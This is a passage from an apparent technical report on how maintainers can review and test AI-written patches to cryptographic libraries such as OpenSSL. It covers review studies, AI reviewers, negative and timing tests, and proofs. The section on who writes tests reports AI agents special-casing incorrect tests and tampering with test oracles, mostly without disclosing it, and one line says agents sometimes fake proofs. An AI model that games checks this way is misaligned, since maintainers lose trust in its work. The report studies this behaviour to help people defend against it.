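Reviewers mostly caught flaws they could recognise from a few lines, and mostly missed those that could only be found by running the code or understanding a larger part of it. The last row is the most worrying for a cryptographic library because that category includes failures to check a signature properly. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but the rows for input validation and access control show the same pattern.

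The researchers found the caught flaws by searching review comments for words such as "overflow" and "race", and took the missed ones from the project's bug tracker, so these numbers aren't detection rates. The search may have favoured flaws with a distinctive name, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is probably too large for the search method to explain.

Paul and colleagues also found that reviewers were more likely to miss a flaw when the change touched more directories. They were more likely to catch it if they had often reviewed the same file before or if the review stayed open longer. The odds of catching a flaw were about 4.5 times as high when the change was a bug fix. This is encouraging because most of the agents' patches to OpenSSL are fixes. The number of reviewers made no significant difference.

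People who had done more reviews in total were less likely to catch a flaw. They may have been tired or rushed, or spotting security flaws may take skills that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach, but the study could not distinguish between these explanations.

### Asking reviewers to look for vulnerabilities

Reviewers often miss security flaws because they are thinking about something else. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 developers to review a Java change with two planted vulnerabilities. The code wrote sensitive information to a log, and it hashed passwords with MD5, an algorithm that has been unsafe for years. Some participants received ordinary instructions, some were told to focus on security, and others also received a checklist:

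| Instructions | Found the leak | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 1 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| Focus on security | 19 of 41 | 25 of 41 |
| Focus on security, with a general checklist | 16 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| Focus on security, with a checklist written for this change | 19 of 41 | 28 of 41 |

Asking reviewers to look for vulnerabilities made a large difference, but neither checklist added a significant improvement. One participant given ordinary instructions admitted to knowing little about cryptography and said, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." If every reviewer assumes this, nobody does the assessment. The easiest improvement for a maintainer is to assign one person per patch to look for vulnerabilities.

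The checklist result is also a reason not to expect too much from the reading order above. Its steps require the reviewer to produce something, such as a list of callers, which may work better than ticking boxes, but this experiment gives no evidence that it would. How much any instruction helps also depends on what the reviewer knows. About 40% of the developers whom Braz and colleagues told to focus on security still missed MD5, and most of those who gave a reason blamed a lack of knowledge or experience. Far fewer developers know which values an ECDSA verifier must refuse than know that MD5 is weak.

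### How people judge AI-written code

Careful reviewers do stop bad AI patches that have passed their tests. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR recruited four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's automated tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch. After adjusting for inconsistency between reviewers, METR concluded that the maintainers would have refused roughly half of the patches that passed. Some were refused over style, but others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem.

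To measure how consistently maintainers review patches, METR included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They had no access to the projects' automated checks, which may have made them stricter, and standards may have changed since the original merge. But the figure still suggests that whether a patch is accepted depends partly on who reviews it. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do better.

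Projects don't always review AI-generated patches carefully. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi and Turzo (2026) identified 675 security-related pull requests among more than 33,000 by AI agents. Projects merged many of the ones that had flaws. When they rejected a pull request, the reason was often inactivity or missing tests.

Developers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 65% reported less initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in human ones. If doubt remained after review, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human one. Respondents were also less willing to accept test coverage as sufficient evidence and more inclined to reason through the critical cases themselves, which is the right approach for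 cryptographic code.

Experiments suggest that people may not behave as they say they do. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Labelling the code as written by a person or an AI had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. The study supports keeping patches simple and suggests that labelling a patch as AI-written won't necessarily make anyone read it more closely.

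An author's seniority may influence reviewers more than disclosed AI use does. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the code the same but varied the labels on it. Disclosing AI use didn't affect how reviewers rated the code or its author, but the author's seniority affected both ratings. The participants worked where AI use was already normal. In an earlier study at a large technology company, only reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves marked down AI-assisted work.

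Well-known security researchers submit many of the AI-written patches to OpenSSL, so the submitter's seniority could have an important effect on review. A researcher's reputation is some evidence of how well they check their work, but a reviewer can't use it to determine whether a particular line is correct. A maintainer could ask reviewers for their opinion of the patch before revealing who sent it.

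### AI as a reviewer

OpenSSL's maintainers can run AISLE's system on a pull request before merging it. Fort reports that in 2025 this stopped several vulnerabilities from reaching a release. One was a double-free (freeing the same memory twice) in code that checks whether a certificate is still valid. Another was in OpenSSL's RSA code, which used memory after freeing it. Chromium OS reviewers missed nearly all the flaws of this general type, so an AI reviewer could be a useful addition to human review. But Fort gives no figures for false alarms or missed flaws, and doesn't say whether the system does better on small pull requests.

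More detail is available from audits of whole libraries. zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 1* describes seven bugs in CIRCL, an experimental cryptographic library from the internet company Cloudflare. zkSecurity is an auditing firm that sells its own AI audit agent, zkao. Its staff confirmed each bug, and Cloudflare has fixed all seven:

| Bug in CIRCL | AI's severity rating | Cloudflare's rating |
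|---|---|---|
| Rounding errors produced wrong shares of an RSA key | Critical | Low |
| A proof could set the strength of its own check | High | Low |
| A check on combined signatures allowed repeated messages | Medium | High |
| A proof check ignored a minus sign | High | Low |
| A connection could go ahead without a required shared key | Medium | Medium |
| Overflow and rounding corrupted shared RSA signatures | High | Medium |
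| Users could decrypt messages they had no right to read | Critical | Critical |

The last bug closely resembles the historical failures. CIRCL can encrypt a message so that only people with certain attributes can read it, such as those who work in finance and are in the United States. For an "and" condition, the code should split a secret so that neither half is enough alone. Instead, the code generated a random share but overwrote it, leaving one side with the whole secret and the other with nothing. Authorised users could still decrypt messages, so the fault did not show in ordinary use. zkSecurity writes that many models would detect the mistake but classify it as untidy code.

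The shared key was missing because CIRCL's developers had used the wrong symbol in a `case`. Go separates alternatives there with commas, but they had used `|`, which combines two numbers into one. The combined value matched only one of the two intended modes, so the program skipped the check in the other. A person could easily read `|` as "or" and miss the mistake, while a model that is proficient in Go is good at catching this kind of error.

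The AI's severity rating matched Cloudflare's for only two of the seven bugs. It was higher for four and lower for one. The bug it rated lower was a well-known weakness in combined signatures. According to zkSecurity, the model identified the attack but lowered its rating because callers were supposed to check that the messages differed. Cloudflare's ratings are also imperfect, since they reflect the risk to its own services, and another user of the library might face a much greater one. A maintainer can use an AI reviewer's findings without accepting its severity ratings.

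zkSecurity's audit of bron-crypto, a library for splitting signing keys among several parties, produced 30 findings. The firm had one model search for bugs and another check the results, then swapped their roles. It describes four bugs in detail, and the developers fixed the rest before the firm had time to validate them. One function, meant to check whether a point was on an elliptic curve, rejected valid points and accepted invalid ones. Another, meant to check for zero, checked for one instead because someone had copied the function above it. zkSecurity calls these "essentially 'typo' bugs", but they had still reached the library.

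Both audits show that AI can find real flaws in cryptographic code, including simple ones that people have overlooked. They don't show how many flaws it misses. They also covered existing libraries, and reviewing a patch is slightly different because the reviewer has less code to search but must also judge whether the change achieves its purpose.

### Whether a second model's approval is independent evidence

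A project could ask one model to write a patch and another to approve it. The approval is weaker evidence that the patch is correct if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

If 60 of 100 patches are correct, a reviewer that approves 90% of correct patches and 30% of wrong ones will approve 54 correct patches and 12 wrong ones, so 18% of the approved patches are wrong. Also requiring approval from a second reviewer with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes would cut that to about 7%. If the second reviewer makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it approves the same 66 patches and the share stays at 18%.

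Real models fall somewhere in between, and nobody has measured where for patches to cryptographic libraries. There are signs that the overlap is large. zkSecurity found that repeated runs with the same model and similar prompts produced roughly the same set of bugs, which means they also missed roughly the same ones. In 1Password's study, AI graders mostly overlooked an error that was also in their reference answer. Practitioners in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) worried that an error could pass unnoticed if AI both wrote and reviewed the code.

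A different model or method can find bugs that the first one missed. Claude Opus 4.6 found five of the first six bugs in CIRCL. GPT-5.3 mostly checked Claude's findings, but it found the missing-shared-key bug by itself. zkao then found the decryption flaw that neither model had reported. When zkSecurity repeated the scan a few weeks later with newer versions of both models, GPT found more bugs and Claude was useful only for checking them. A project that picks a reviewer for its strengths should therefore test it again after every update.

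Maintainers can make the second review more independent by using a model from another company and not showing it the first agent's explanation. They should give it the old code, the new code and the relevant part of the standard, then ask for an input that the patch handles wrongly, because a general request for approval tends to get a general answer.

Before relying on an AI reviewer, maintainers can give it patches with planted faults and measure what it misses. If it misses 8 out of 20 removed checks, then its finding no problems in a patch is weak evidence that the patch is safe. The planted faults should be new, because a model may recognise famous ones like Apple's from its training.

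If a model produces an invalid signature that the patched library accepts, anyone can run the example and confirm the bug, even if the same model wrote the patch. A model's approval of a patch can't be confirmed this way. It can help a maintainer decide which patch to read first, but it shouldn't replace a human reading of code that checks signatures or handles keys.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 34 participants decided whether to accept code changes after seeing an AI's recommendation with varying amounts of explanation. They trusted the AI more when it explained more, but they were no more likely to follow its advice. The experiment is too small to settle how explanations affect decisions, but it shows that explanations can increase trust in an AI reviewer without making it more accurate.

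### When there are more patches than reviewers

Review takes time from people who have little to spare. Sadowski and colleagues cite a survey in which open-source developers reported spending 6.4 hours a week on it. Suppose only one person knows a library's certificate code, and that person has six hours a week for review. If a patch takes three hours to read properly, they can review two a week. If agents send ten, each gets 36 minutes, and the extra fixes may leave the library less safe than before.

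Finding more bugs makes the shortage of reviewers worse. zkSecurity scanned more than 200 cryptographic projects and collected over a thousand candidate findings. Its experts have to check each one before reporting it, which the firm calls its biggest bottleneck. Agents can save maintainers from writing a fix, but a reviewer still has to understand the flaw, and that may be most of the work when the flaw is a subtle one in cryptographic code.

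Adding reviewers may not help much either. In the Chromium OS study, reviewers who knew the file were more likely to catch a flaw, but the number of reviewers made no significant difference. Training new experts takes longer than the weeks between a report and a release. It is also unclear how people will cope with a steady flow of AI-written patches. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of fatigue and excessive trust in automation among people reviewing them.

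It is more practical to make submitters do more of the checking, as Trail of Bits does in Patch the Planet. SRLabs recommends acting on a finding only if it comes with a small example that reproduces the fault, a failing test, or an explanation of how untrusted input reaches the dangerous code. It also suggests removing duplicates and limiting the number of AI findings per pull request. The curl project, which maintains a widely used data-transfer tool, went further and ended its bug bounty in January 2026 to reduce the burden of low-quality reports.

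Projects also need to refuse patches that have no clear benefit. SRLabs describes a change to OpenSC, a smart card library, that replaced a function partly because it kept triggering automated warnings. One observer thought the maintainers wanted fewer reports and didn't necessarily expect the code to become safer. The replacement may have been harmless, but the Debian maintainer who weakened OpenSSL's random number generator was also trying to get rid of a warning. Reviewing such patches also takes time that a real vulnerability might need.

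Reviewing by hand before using AI can also save time. SRLabs starts its own audits by hand and brings in AI later to look for gaps, because its experts would otherwise have to sort through a flood of findings before they understood the system. For a patch, the human reviewer could read the code first and then ask a model what they missed. This takes no extra work and keeps the model's opinion from shaping the first reading.

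The strongest argument against limiting patches is that the vulnerabilities exist whether or not anyone has time to review the fixes. Other people may find a flaw before its fix comes out, as with Casal's certificate-request flaw. If the flaw is serious, a maintainer may have to put other work aside and review the fix fully at once. A Low-severity flaw in a rarely used feature can usually wait for someone who knows the code, and an optional clean-up can wait indefinitely.

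## Testing what the library must refuse and what it must not leak

A reviewer who suspects that a patch has weakened a check can often find out with a test. The project's existing tests may not help, because most check only legitimate use. If someone deleted the signature check from `verify_message`, the imaginary function in the review example, so that it always returned 1, every test that used a genuine message would still pass.

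Code coverage, the share of lines that the tests run, doesn't reveal the problem either. GoLab's conference talk announcement *Your tests pass, but do they work?* (2026) points out that a test suite can reach 100% coverage without checking any results. A test with a genuine message runs the line that compares signatures, so that line counts as covered even if no test would fail if it were removed.

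The project needs negative tests to catch a missing check. Code that handles secrets also needs timing tests, because a timing leak doesn't change any output.

### A forged tag on an empty message

CVE-2026-75803, which OpenSSL fixed in August 2026, shows how specific a negative test may have to be. OpenSSL gives programs two ways to decrypt a message that carries an authentication tag. The streaming interface takes the message in pieces and checks the tag in a final call. The one-shot function, `EVP_Cipher()`, decrypts the message and checks the tag in one call. Mraz explains that with the ciphers ChaCha20-Poly1305 and AES-OCB, `EVP_Cipher()` skipped the tag check if the ciphertext was empty and could still report success.

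An empty message can still matter because the tag in these ciphers also protects unencrypted associated data, such as a header. A program could receive an empty message with a forged header and act on the header as if OpenSSL had authenticated it.

In the pseudocode below, `decrypt` stands for the one-shot function. The flawed versions pass the first test and fail the second:

```
# Test 1: accept a genuine message
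text, tag = encrypt(key, nonce, header, "hello")
assert decrypt(key, nonce, header, text, tag) == ACCEPTED

# Test 2: refuse a forged tag on an empty message
text, tag = encrypt(key, nonce, header, "")
assert decrypt(key, nonce, header, text, flip_one_bit(tag)) == REFUSED
```

Even the most obvious negative test, which changes the tag on an ordinary message, would have passed. Only one of the four combinations exposed the flaw:

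| Message | Genuine tag | Forged tag |
|---|---|---|
| Not empty | Accepted, correctly | Refused, correctly |
| Empty | Accepted, correctly | Accepted, wrongly |

OpenSSL rated the flaw Low severity. Its documentation advises applications not to use `EVP_Cipher()`, and its own TLS code doesn't call the function. But OpenSSL's *CVE-2026-75803* (2026) lists 3.0.0 as the first affected version, so the flaw was in released versions for almost five years. Billy Brumley of the Rochester Institute of Technology reported it and wrote the fix.

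In June, OpenSSL fixed CVE-2026-45445, a flaw Gaynor had reported in `EVP_Cipher()`, only two months after adding a thorough test of that function. According to OpenSSL, the function ignored the nonce supplied by the program when used with AES-OCB, so every message under one key used the same nonce and lost its confidentiality. A test that encrypted and decrypted through the function would have passed, because both directions made the same mistake.

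The June fix added 13 lines to the cipher and more than 260 lines of tests. In AlmaLinux's copy of the patch, the new test encrypts with one interface and decrypts with the other, then swaps them. It covers seven cipher settings, including both ciphers affected in August, each with and without associated data. The runs without associated data are essential because programs send associated data through the streaming interface, which sets the nonce correctly and would hide the fault.

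But every tag in this test is genuine and the only message is 37 bytes long, so the test passes whether or not the August flaw is present.

The June releases also fixed a similar flaw in other ciphers, and this time the developers wrote a negative test. NVD's *CVE-2026-45446* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, says an attacker could forge empty messages with any associated data. *Fix handling of empty-ciphertext messages in AES-SIV* (Belyavskiy, 2026) corrected the flaw in one of these ciphers, AES-SIV. OpenSSL stored the result of the last tag check, so if a program reused the same decryption object without setting the key again, an empty message could be accepted because an earlier message had passed. The fix resets the stored result to failure.

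Belyavskiy's test decrypts a genuine message, then reuses the object for an empty message with a forged header and a tag of zeros. The test passes only if OpenSSL refuses the second message. Similar tests for every authenticated cipher, through both interfaces, would probably have exposed the August flaw.

An older edit may explain part of that flaw. In 2019, passing OpenSSL an empty piece of data partway through a message could change the result. Caswell (2019), in *[openssl] master update*, made several ciphers return success immediately when the length was zero. Its test used a genuine message with an empty piece in the middle. For ChaCha20-Poly1305, the early return fits the behaviour in the August advisory, but for AES-OCB it was in the streaming code. The advisory doesn't name a cause.

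Negative tests should also vary the settings that a message carries. Another flaw fixed in June let an attacker relabel an encrypted CMS message so that OpenSSL used a cipher with no tag. The attacker could also shorten the tag to one byte, which has only 256 possible values. A test that flips bits in a full-length tag would miss both problems. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-5479 wolfSSL EVP ChaCha20-Poly1305 AEAD authentication tag*, wolfSSL also had a decryption path that returned the message without verifying its tag.

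### Tools for testing refusals

Developers don't have to invent every bad input themselves. Several public test suites and methods cover common mistakes:

| Tool or method | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer vectors | Compares the library's output with published results for fixed inputs | Inputs outside the list, which often contains only valid data |
| Wycheproof | Tries inputs based on known cryptographic mistakes, each labelled valid or invalid | New mistakes, and functions that the project doesn't connect to the tests |
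| x509-limbo | Presents certificate chains that the library should accept or reject | Faults in the rest of the TLS handshake |
| BoGo, from Google's BoringSSL | Connects the library to a TLS implementation that can misbehave on purpose | Faults outside TLS, and any tests the project has switched off |
| tlsfuzzer | Sends scripted TLS messages, valid and malformed, and checks each reply | Most faults in client code, and sequences that nobody has scripted |
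| Fuzzing | Generates huge numbers of inputs and looks for crashes | Wrong answers that don't cause a crash |
| Comparison with a second implementation | Gives both programs the same inputs and looks for different answers | Mistakes that both programs make |

BoGo is a good answer to the difficulty Langley described after Apple's `goto fail` flaw. Its TLS server can behave correctly for most of the handshake and then send a bad signature, so developers don't have to build a faulty server just for one test.

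A test suite covers only the functions its tests call. A test with a forged tag on an empty message could have caught CVE-2026-75803, but only if it called `EVP_Cipher()`.

Known-answer tests can cover many more inputs than a project would want to store. Valsorda promotes accumulated vectors, in which the test generates many inputs from a fixed seed and hashes all the outputs together, so the project stores only the final hash. If the hash changes, something is wrong, but the developers still have to find which input caused it.

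Fuzzing can find more than crashes if the developer adds a condition that must always hold. For a signature check, the fuzzer could start with a genuine signed message, change it, and stop with an error if the library still accepts it. The fuzzer also has to reach the relevant code. Valsorda has written that fuzzing should have caught a 2022 vulnerability in OpenSSL's handling of Punycode, the encoding for domain names with non-English characters.

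Comparing implementations is especially useful when an agent rewrites code, because the old version can serve as the second implementation. Testing both versions of Java's ECDSA code with a signature of two zeros would have exposed the flaw in the rewrite. When two versions disagree, a person still has to consult the standard, since the old version may be wrong.

These tests need to run on every type of processor the library supports. Pocs (2026), in *Fix OCB AES-NI/HW stream path unauthenticated/unencrypted trailing bytes*, describes a fault that affected AES-OCB only when OpenSSL used a processor's built-in AES instructions. OpenSSL encrypted the full blocks correctly but then went back to the start of the buffer to process the remainder, which left the last bytes of the message unencrypted. A test on a machine without those instructions would have missed the fault.

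Some failures start inside the library and can happen without an unusual message. AlmaLinux's package update *Redefine sslarch for x86_64_v2 arch* includes a patch for a function that creates a secret and encrypts it with an RSA key. Before the patch, the function could report success and leave the secret available even if the encryption had failed. The patched function accepts the result only if it has exactly the expected length. Developers can test this kind of code by forcing each internal call to fail and checking that the outer function also reports failure.

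### Breaking the code to test the tests

Mutation testing checks whether a test suite would detect a mistake. A tool makes a small change to the code, such as replacing "equal" with "not equal", and runs the tests. If they all pass, the suite doesn't effectively test that part of the code.

In *Go Assembly Mutation Testing*, Valsorda describes a tool he was building for Go's cryptographic assembly, the hand-written processor instructions in its fastest routines. A 2017 bug prompted the work. One of his colleagues at Cloudflare found a valid certificate that Go rejected because a subtraction routine for the P-256 elliptic curve mishandled a carry. Valsorda and Sean Devlin later showed that the bug could let an attacker recover a key.

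Tests had missed the bug because random inputs set that carry only once in 2³² (about 4.3 billion) attempts. A million random tests would have had roughly a 0.02% chance of triggering it, and a billion only about 21%.

Line coverage is particularly misleading for constant-time code. Subtraction modulo *p* has two possible results, *a* − *b* or *a* − *b* + *p*. Constant-time code calculates both and then selects one, whereas ordinary code would calculate only the one it needed. Every line therefore runs in every test, even if no test ever uses one of the two results.

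Valsorda's tool changes one instruction at a time. It replaces an addition that includes a carry with one that ignores the carry, and then with one that always adds a carry. It changes an instruction that selects between two results so that it always takes the first, and then so that it always takes the second. Each change leaves the rest of the calculation intact, because a crash would make the tests fail for an irrelevant reason.

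Valsorda first tried the tool on Go's P-256 code for 64-bit ARM processors. It found several untested instructions, including some in the subtraction routine, the operation that had contained the 2017 bug on Intel processors. The tests would not have caught a mistake in these instructions, though the tool didn't show that there was one. Writing the missing tests was sometimes very hard because the rare case occurred deep inside a function. Valsorda took this as a sign that the code needed to be split into smaller operations.

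For an agent's patch, a maintainer can use the same method on the changed function and its callers. They remove each length, range, signature and error check in turn and run the tests. If the tests still pass without a check, they write a negative test for it before accepting the patch. This limited version is usually practical, but a full run can be slow, since 1,000 mutations with a 30-second test suite would take more than eight hours.

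Mutation testing can't detect a missing check, such as the one left out of Java's rewrite. Some mutations also leave the program's behaviour unchanged, so a person has to decide whether each surviving mutation reveals a gap in the tests.

### Why someone else should write tests too

An agent that misunderstands a requirement can put the same misunderstanding into its patch and its tests. The agent that made `verify_message` return −1 could easily have written a test that expected −1. The test would have passed and made the patch look better supported, even though the patch let an attacker bypass the signature check.

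Agents also sometimes fit code to a test when they can't find an honest solution. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave three current Claude models programming tasks whose visible tests no correct solution could pass. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 (21.7%), every time by adding a special case for the incorrect test. Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. No model passed any of the half of the tasks whose tests contradicted each other, so Sonnet's rate on the other half was 43%.

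These were small exercises in Python, so the rates probably don't carry over directly to a cryptographic library. But a library's old tests can also be wrong. If an old test requires the library to accept a one-byte tag, for example, a correct fix will make that test fail. To make the test pass, an agent could exempt that tag from the fix, which would leave part of the vulnerability open.

Sonnet and Opus special-cased tests in 52 runs and didn't mention it during any of them, but they disclosed it every time Ghosh asked for a final report. Telling Sonnet not to special-case tests cut the number of such solutions from 22 to 1 on the same 60 tasks. A maintainer should therefore include that instruction in the brief and ask the agent to report any test it couldn't pass without a special case, but will still need an independent test.

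*The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this behaviour "visible-test overfitting". It uses "test-oracle tampering" for changes to whatever decides if the code is correct, including tests, expected outputs and markers that skip a test. Some examples are fairly harmless. In one Django task, an agent noted an instruction not to modify the tests and then added a separate test file, which broke the limits of the task but didn't make a wrong answer pass.

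The agent can still propose tests, and some may be useful. But a person should write the main negative tests from the standard before reading the patch, and keep some of them out of the agent's workspace. The project should run them on a clean copy that the agent can't edit. It should also run each test for a bug fix on the old code to confirm that the test fails there, since a test that passes on both versions doesn't test the fix.

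### How running time reveals a secret

Suppose a device checks a four-digit code one digit at a time and stops at the first wrong digit. Each comparison takes one microsecond, and the correct code is 7294:

| Guess | Digits compared | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1 | 1 microsecond |
| 7000 | 2 | 2 microseconds |
| 7200 | 3 | 3 microseconds |
| 7290 | 4 | 4 microseconds |

Someone who can measure these times can find the code in at most 40 guesses, instead of up to 10,000. They try each value for the first digit, keep the one that takes longest, and move on to the next digit. The last digit takes the same time whether it is right or wrong, but the device accepts the right one.

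The same weakness would be much worse in a check of a 16-byte authentication tag. Each byte has 256 possible values, so an attacker would need at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 different guesses instead of up to 2¹²⁸. But one comparison takes about a nanosecond, and other activity on the computer and network causes much larger variations in timing, so the attacker has to repeat each guess many times and average the results, which may or may not be feasible.

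A constant-time comparison examines every byte and combines the differences:

```
difference = 0
for i from 0 to 15:
    difference = difference | (received[i] ^ expected[i])
return difference == 0
```

The `^` operation gives zero only if the two bytes match, and `|` keeps any difference found so far. The loop does the same work wherever the first wrong byte is. An agent asked to make this function faster or tidier might add an early return, and every test of its return values would still pass.

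Even careful source code can leak after compilation. Constant-time code often uses a secret bit to choose between two values without an `if`:

```
mask = 0 - secret_bit
result = (a & mask) | (b & ~mask)
```

The mask is all ones if the bit is 1, which selects `a`, and all zeros if the bit is 0, which selects `b`. C specifies what the program must calculate but not how long it may take, so a compiler can recognise the pattern and replace it with a branch, which makes the processor follow different paths for 0 and 1. The result is the same, but the running time may now depend on the secret.

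In 2024, Antoon Purnal of PQShield found that some versions of the Clang compiler inserted a branch on a secret when compiling the reference code for Kyber, the algorithm that became the post-quantum standard ML-KEM. A different compiler version or optimisation setting can therefore create a leak even if the library's code hasn't changed.

### OpenSSL's SM2 timing flaw

CVE-2025-9231 was a timing leak in OpenSSL's code for SM2, a Chinese standard for elliptic-curve signatures. According to AISLE (2025), it arrived with an optimisation for 64-bit ARM processors and stayed in released versions for about two years.

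To sign a message, SM2 multiplies a fixed point on the curve by a new secret number. For speed, the code stores the resulting point in a form with an extra coordinate. Converting the point back requires the modular inverse of that coordinate, and the coordinate depends on the secret number. An attacker who learns a little about these secret numbers from many signatures may be able to work out the private key.

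OpenSSL's ARM code calculated the inverse with a loop that halved numbers while they were even and then subtracted the smaller from the larger. The amount of work depended on the numbers. For instance, 96 can be halved five times before it becomes odd, but 97 is already odd. Every signature was correct, so known-answer tests and comparisons with other libraries could not detect this variation.

AISLE's system found the flaw in August 2025, and the company proposed replacing the variable-time loop. OpenSSL did this in its September release, switching to a general inversion routine that AISLE describes as constant-time.

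It isn't clear how practical an attack would have been. AISLE says its proof of concept showed potential for remote exploitation. OpenSSL is more cautious, saying in the description reproduced in Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9231* (2025) that the reporter measured a timing signal but didn't try to recover a key over a network. OpenSSL also doesn't directly support SM2 certificates in TLS. It still rated the flaw Moderate because a program can add this support through a custom component, according to the OpenSSL explanation reproduced in AISLE's *CVE-2025-9231* (2025).

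The flaw also shows why it matters which machine runs the timing tests. A test on an Intel server would have run different code and could have passed while the ARM version leaked.

### Finding timing leaks

Trail of Bits' *constant time testing*, a guide for reviewing cryptographic code, sorts tools that check for timing leaks into four groups. Formal tools try to prove that no leak exists, and symbolic tools explore many possible paths through the code. The other two groups, statistical tests and dynamic analysis, are usually the easiest to add to an existing test suite.

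A statistical test such as dudect times the code on two groups of inputs, often one fixed input and many random ones. It then compares the averages with a *t*-statistic. For groups of equal size,

*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √((*s*₁² + *s*₂²) / *n*),

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average times, *s*₁ and *s*₂ measure how much the times vary, and *n* is the number of measurements in each group. A common rule treats a value above 4.5, or below −4.5, as evidence of a leak.

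Suppose a secret changes the average running time by 1 nanosecond, while individual times have a standard deviation of 100 nanoseconds. With 10,000 measurements in each group, the expected *t* is only about 0.7, so the test would probably miss the leak. With a million in each group, it rises to about 7.1. A pass therefore means only that the test found no leak with those inputs, on that machine, with that many measurements.

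Dynamic tools track secret data as the program runs, so they don't need timing measurements. In 2010 Langley released ctgrind, which uses Valgrind, the memory checker that produced the warnings in Debian's case. A developer marks the secret data as uninitialised memory, and Valgrind then warns whenever the program uses that data to choose a branch or a memory address. Such a tool should have flagged the inversion loop in OpenSSL's SM2 code if someone had run it on the ARM version and marked the right data.

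Because the tool examines the compiled program, it can also find branches that the compiler added. But it checks only the code that a test runs, and it can miss instructions that take longer for some numbers than others, such as division on certain processors. Some warnings are harmless. For example, revealing that ML-DSA has discarded a candidate signature is safe by design. The developer has to mark such results as public, and a wrong mark can hide a real leak.

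Other tools inspect the compiled instructions without running the program. The documentation for a Trail of Bits plugin, *constant time analysis*, treats division and square-root instructions as errors that developers must fix. It lists conditional branches as warnings, because the tool doesn't determine whether a branch depends on a secret, and many depend only on loop counters or public lengths. Searching for these instructions alone isn't enough, because a table lookup at a secret position can also leak the secret through the processor's memory cache.

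Cryptographers have had such tools for years, but library developers haven't routinely used them. *They're not that hard to mitigate* (Jancar, Fourné and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 44 developers of 27 cryptographic libraries. The developers understood that timing attacks could be serious, but often put other work first because protecting against them seemed to take so much time.

A common complaint was that the tools weren't yet usable "by mere mortals", as Fourné, De Almeida Braga and colleagues put it in their slides. In their follow-up study, *These results must be false* (2024), they asked 24 graduate students to try six tools. All six had usability problems that hindered the work. Fourné and colleagues recommend simpler installation, better examples and output that clearly identifies the leak. Experienced library developers might have coped better than the students, but the survey suggests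 that they face similar obstacles.

*DALC-CT* (2026) looks for constant-time violations in recorded traces of low-level code. Trail of Bits' plugin lets a coding agent run constant-time analysis with a single command, which could remove much of the tedious setup. A person should still confirm which values the agent marked as secret, because the tool can miss a leak of any value the agent left out.

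### A minimum test list

The right tests depend on what the patch changes. If it fits more than one row below, it needs all the tests in those rows:

| Type of change | Minimum tests |
|---|---|
| Any bug fix | Add a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. Run the full suite on every supported platform, with hardware acceleration on and off. |
| Parsing or memory handling | Try the original proof-of-concept input and fuzzed variations of it with memory checks on. Include empty inputs and lengths just below, at and above each limit. |
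| Authentication tags or signatures | Run known-answer vectors and Wycheproof. Try forged tags on empty and ordinary messages through every public function, and include short tags and out-of-range numbers. |
| Certificate verification | Run x509-limbo. Try an expired certificate, one with a forbidden use, and a forgery that copies a trusted root's name and key identifier. |
| TLS handshake | Run BoGo and tlsfuzzer. Send bad signatures and messages in the wrong order, and check that both sides choose the intended algorithms. |
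| Random numbers | Change each source of seed material separately and confirm that the output changes. Statistical tests of the output are not enough. |
| Error handling | Force each internal operation to fail. Confirm that the function reports failure and erases any secrets. |
| Code that handles secrets | Run a secret-tracking tool and a statistical timing test on the release build for each processor type. Inspect the compiled output again after changing the compiler or its settings. |
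| Refactoring or rewriting | Compare the old and new code on valid and invalid inputs. Remove each security check in turn and confirm that a test fails. |

A small project may not have the equipment or expertise for every row. If it can't run timing tests on ARM, for instance, it shouldn't accept an agent's optimisation of secret-handling ARM code until someone else has tested it there.

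## Machine-checked proof, and when a large change is easier to trust

Even a good test suite covers only a small fraction of the inputs that a cryptographic function can receive, while a machine-checked proof covers all of them. A patch of several thousand lines with a proof can be easier to trust than a ten-line patch without one, because a reviewer can check a short statement of what the code must do and let a program check that the code does it. AI agents can now write many of these proofs far more cheaply than people could, although they sometimes fake them.

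### What a proof about code establishes

A machine-checked proof involves a program, a specification that states exactly what the program must do, and a checker. The checker is a separate tool that accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier steps or from a listed assumption. It applies the same test whoever wrote the proof, so a maintainer doesn't have to trust the agent.

Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, illustrate this with a small function simplified from ML-KEM. It has to return the remainder when *x* is divided by 3,329, without using a division instruction:

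```
quotient = (x * 1290168) >> 32
result = x - quotient * 3329
```

The multiplier is 2³² divided by 3,329 and rounded up, and the shift by 32 bits then divides the product by 2³². If *x* is 5,000, the quotient is 1 and the result is 1,671. The one-sentence specification requires the function to finish without an error and return the remainder of *x* divided by 3,329 if *x* is less than 2 × 3,329.

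The proof has to show that no multiplication overflows, that the subtraction never goes below zero and that the result is the right remainder. Ho and colleagues' tools for the proof checker Lean find this proof automatically. A test could also try all 6,658 permitted values of *x*, but a function of two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible input pairs, far too many to test.

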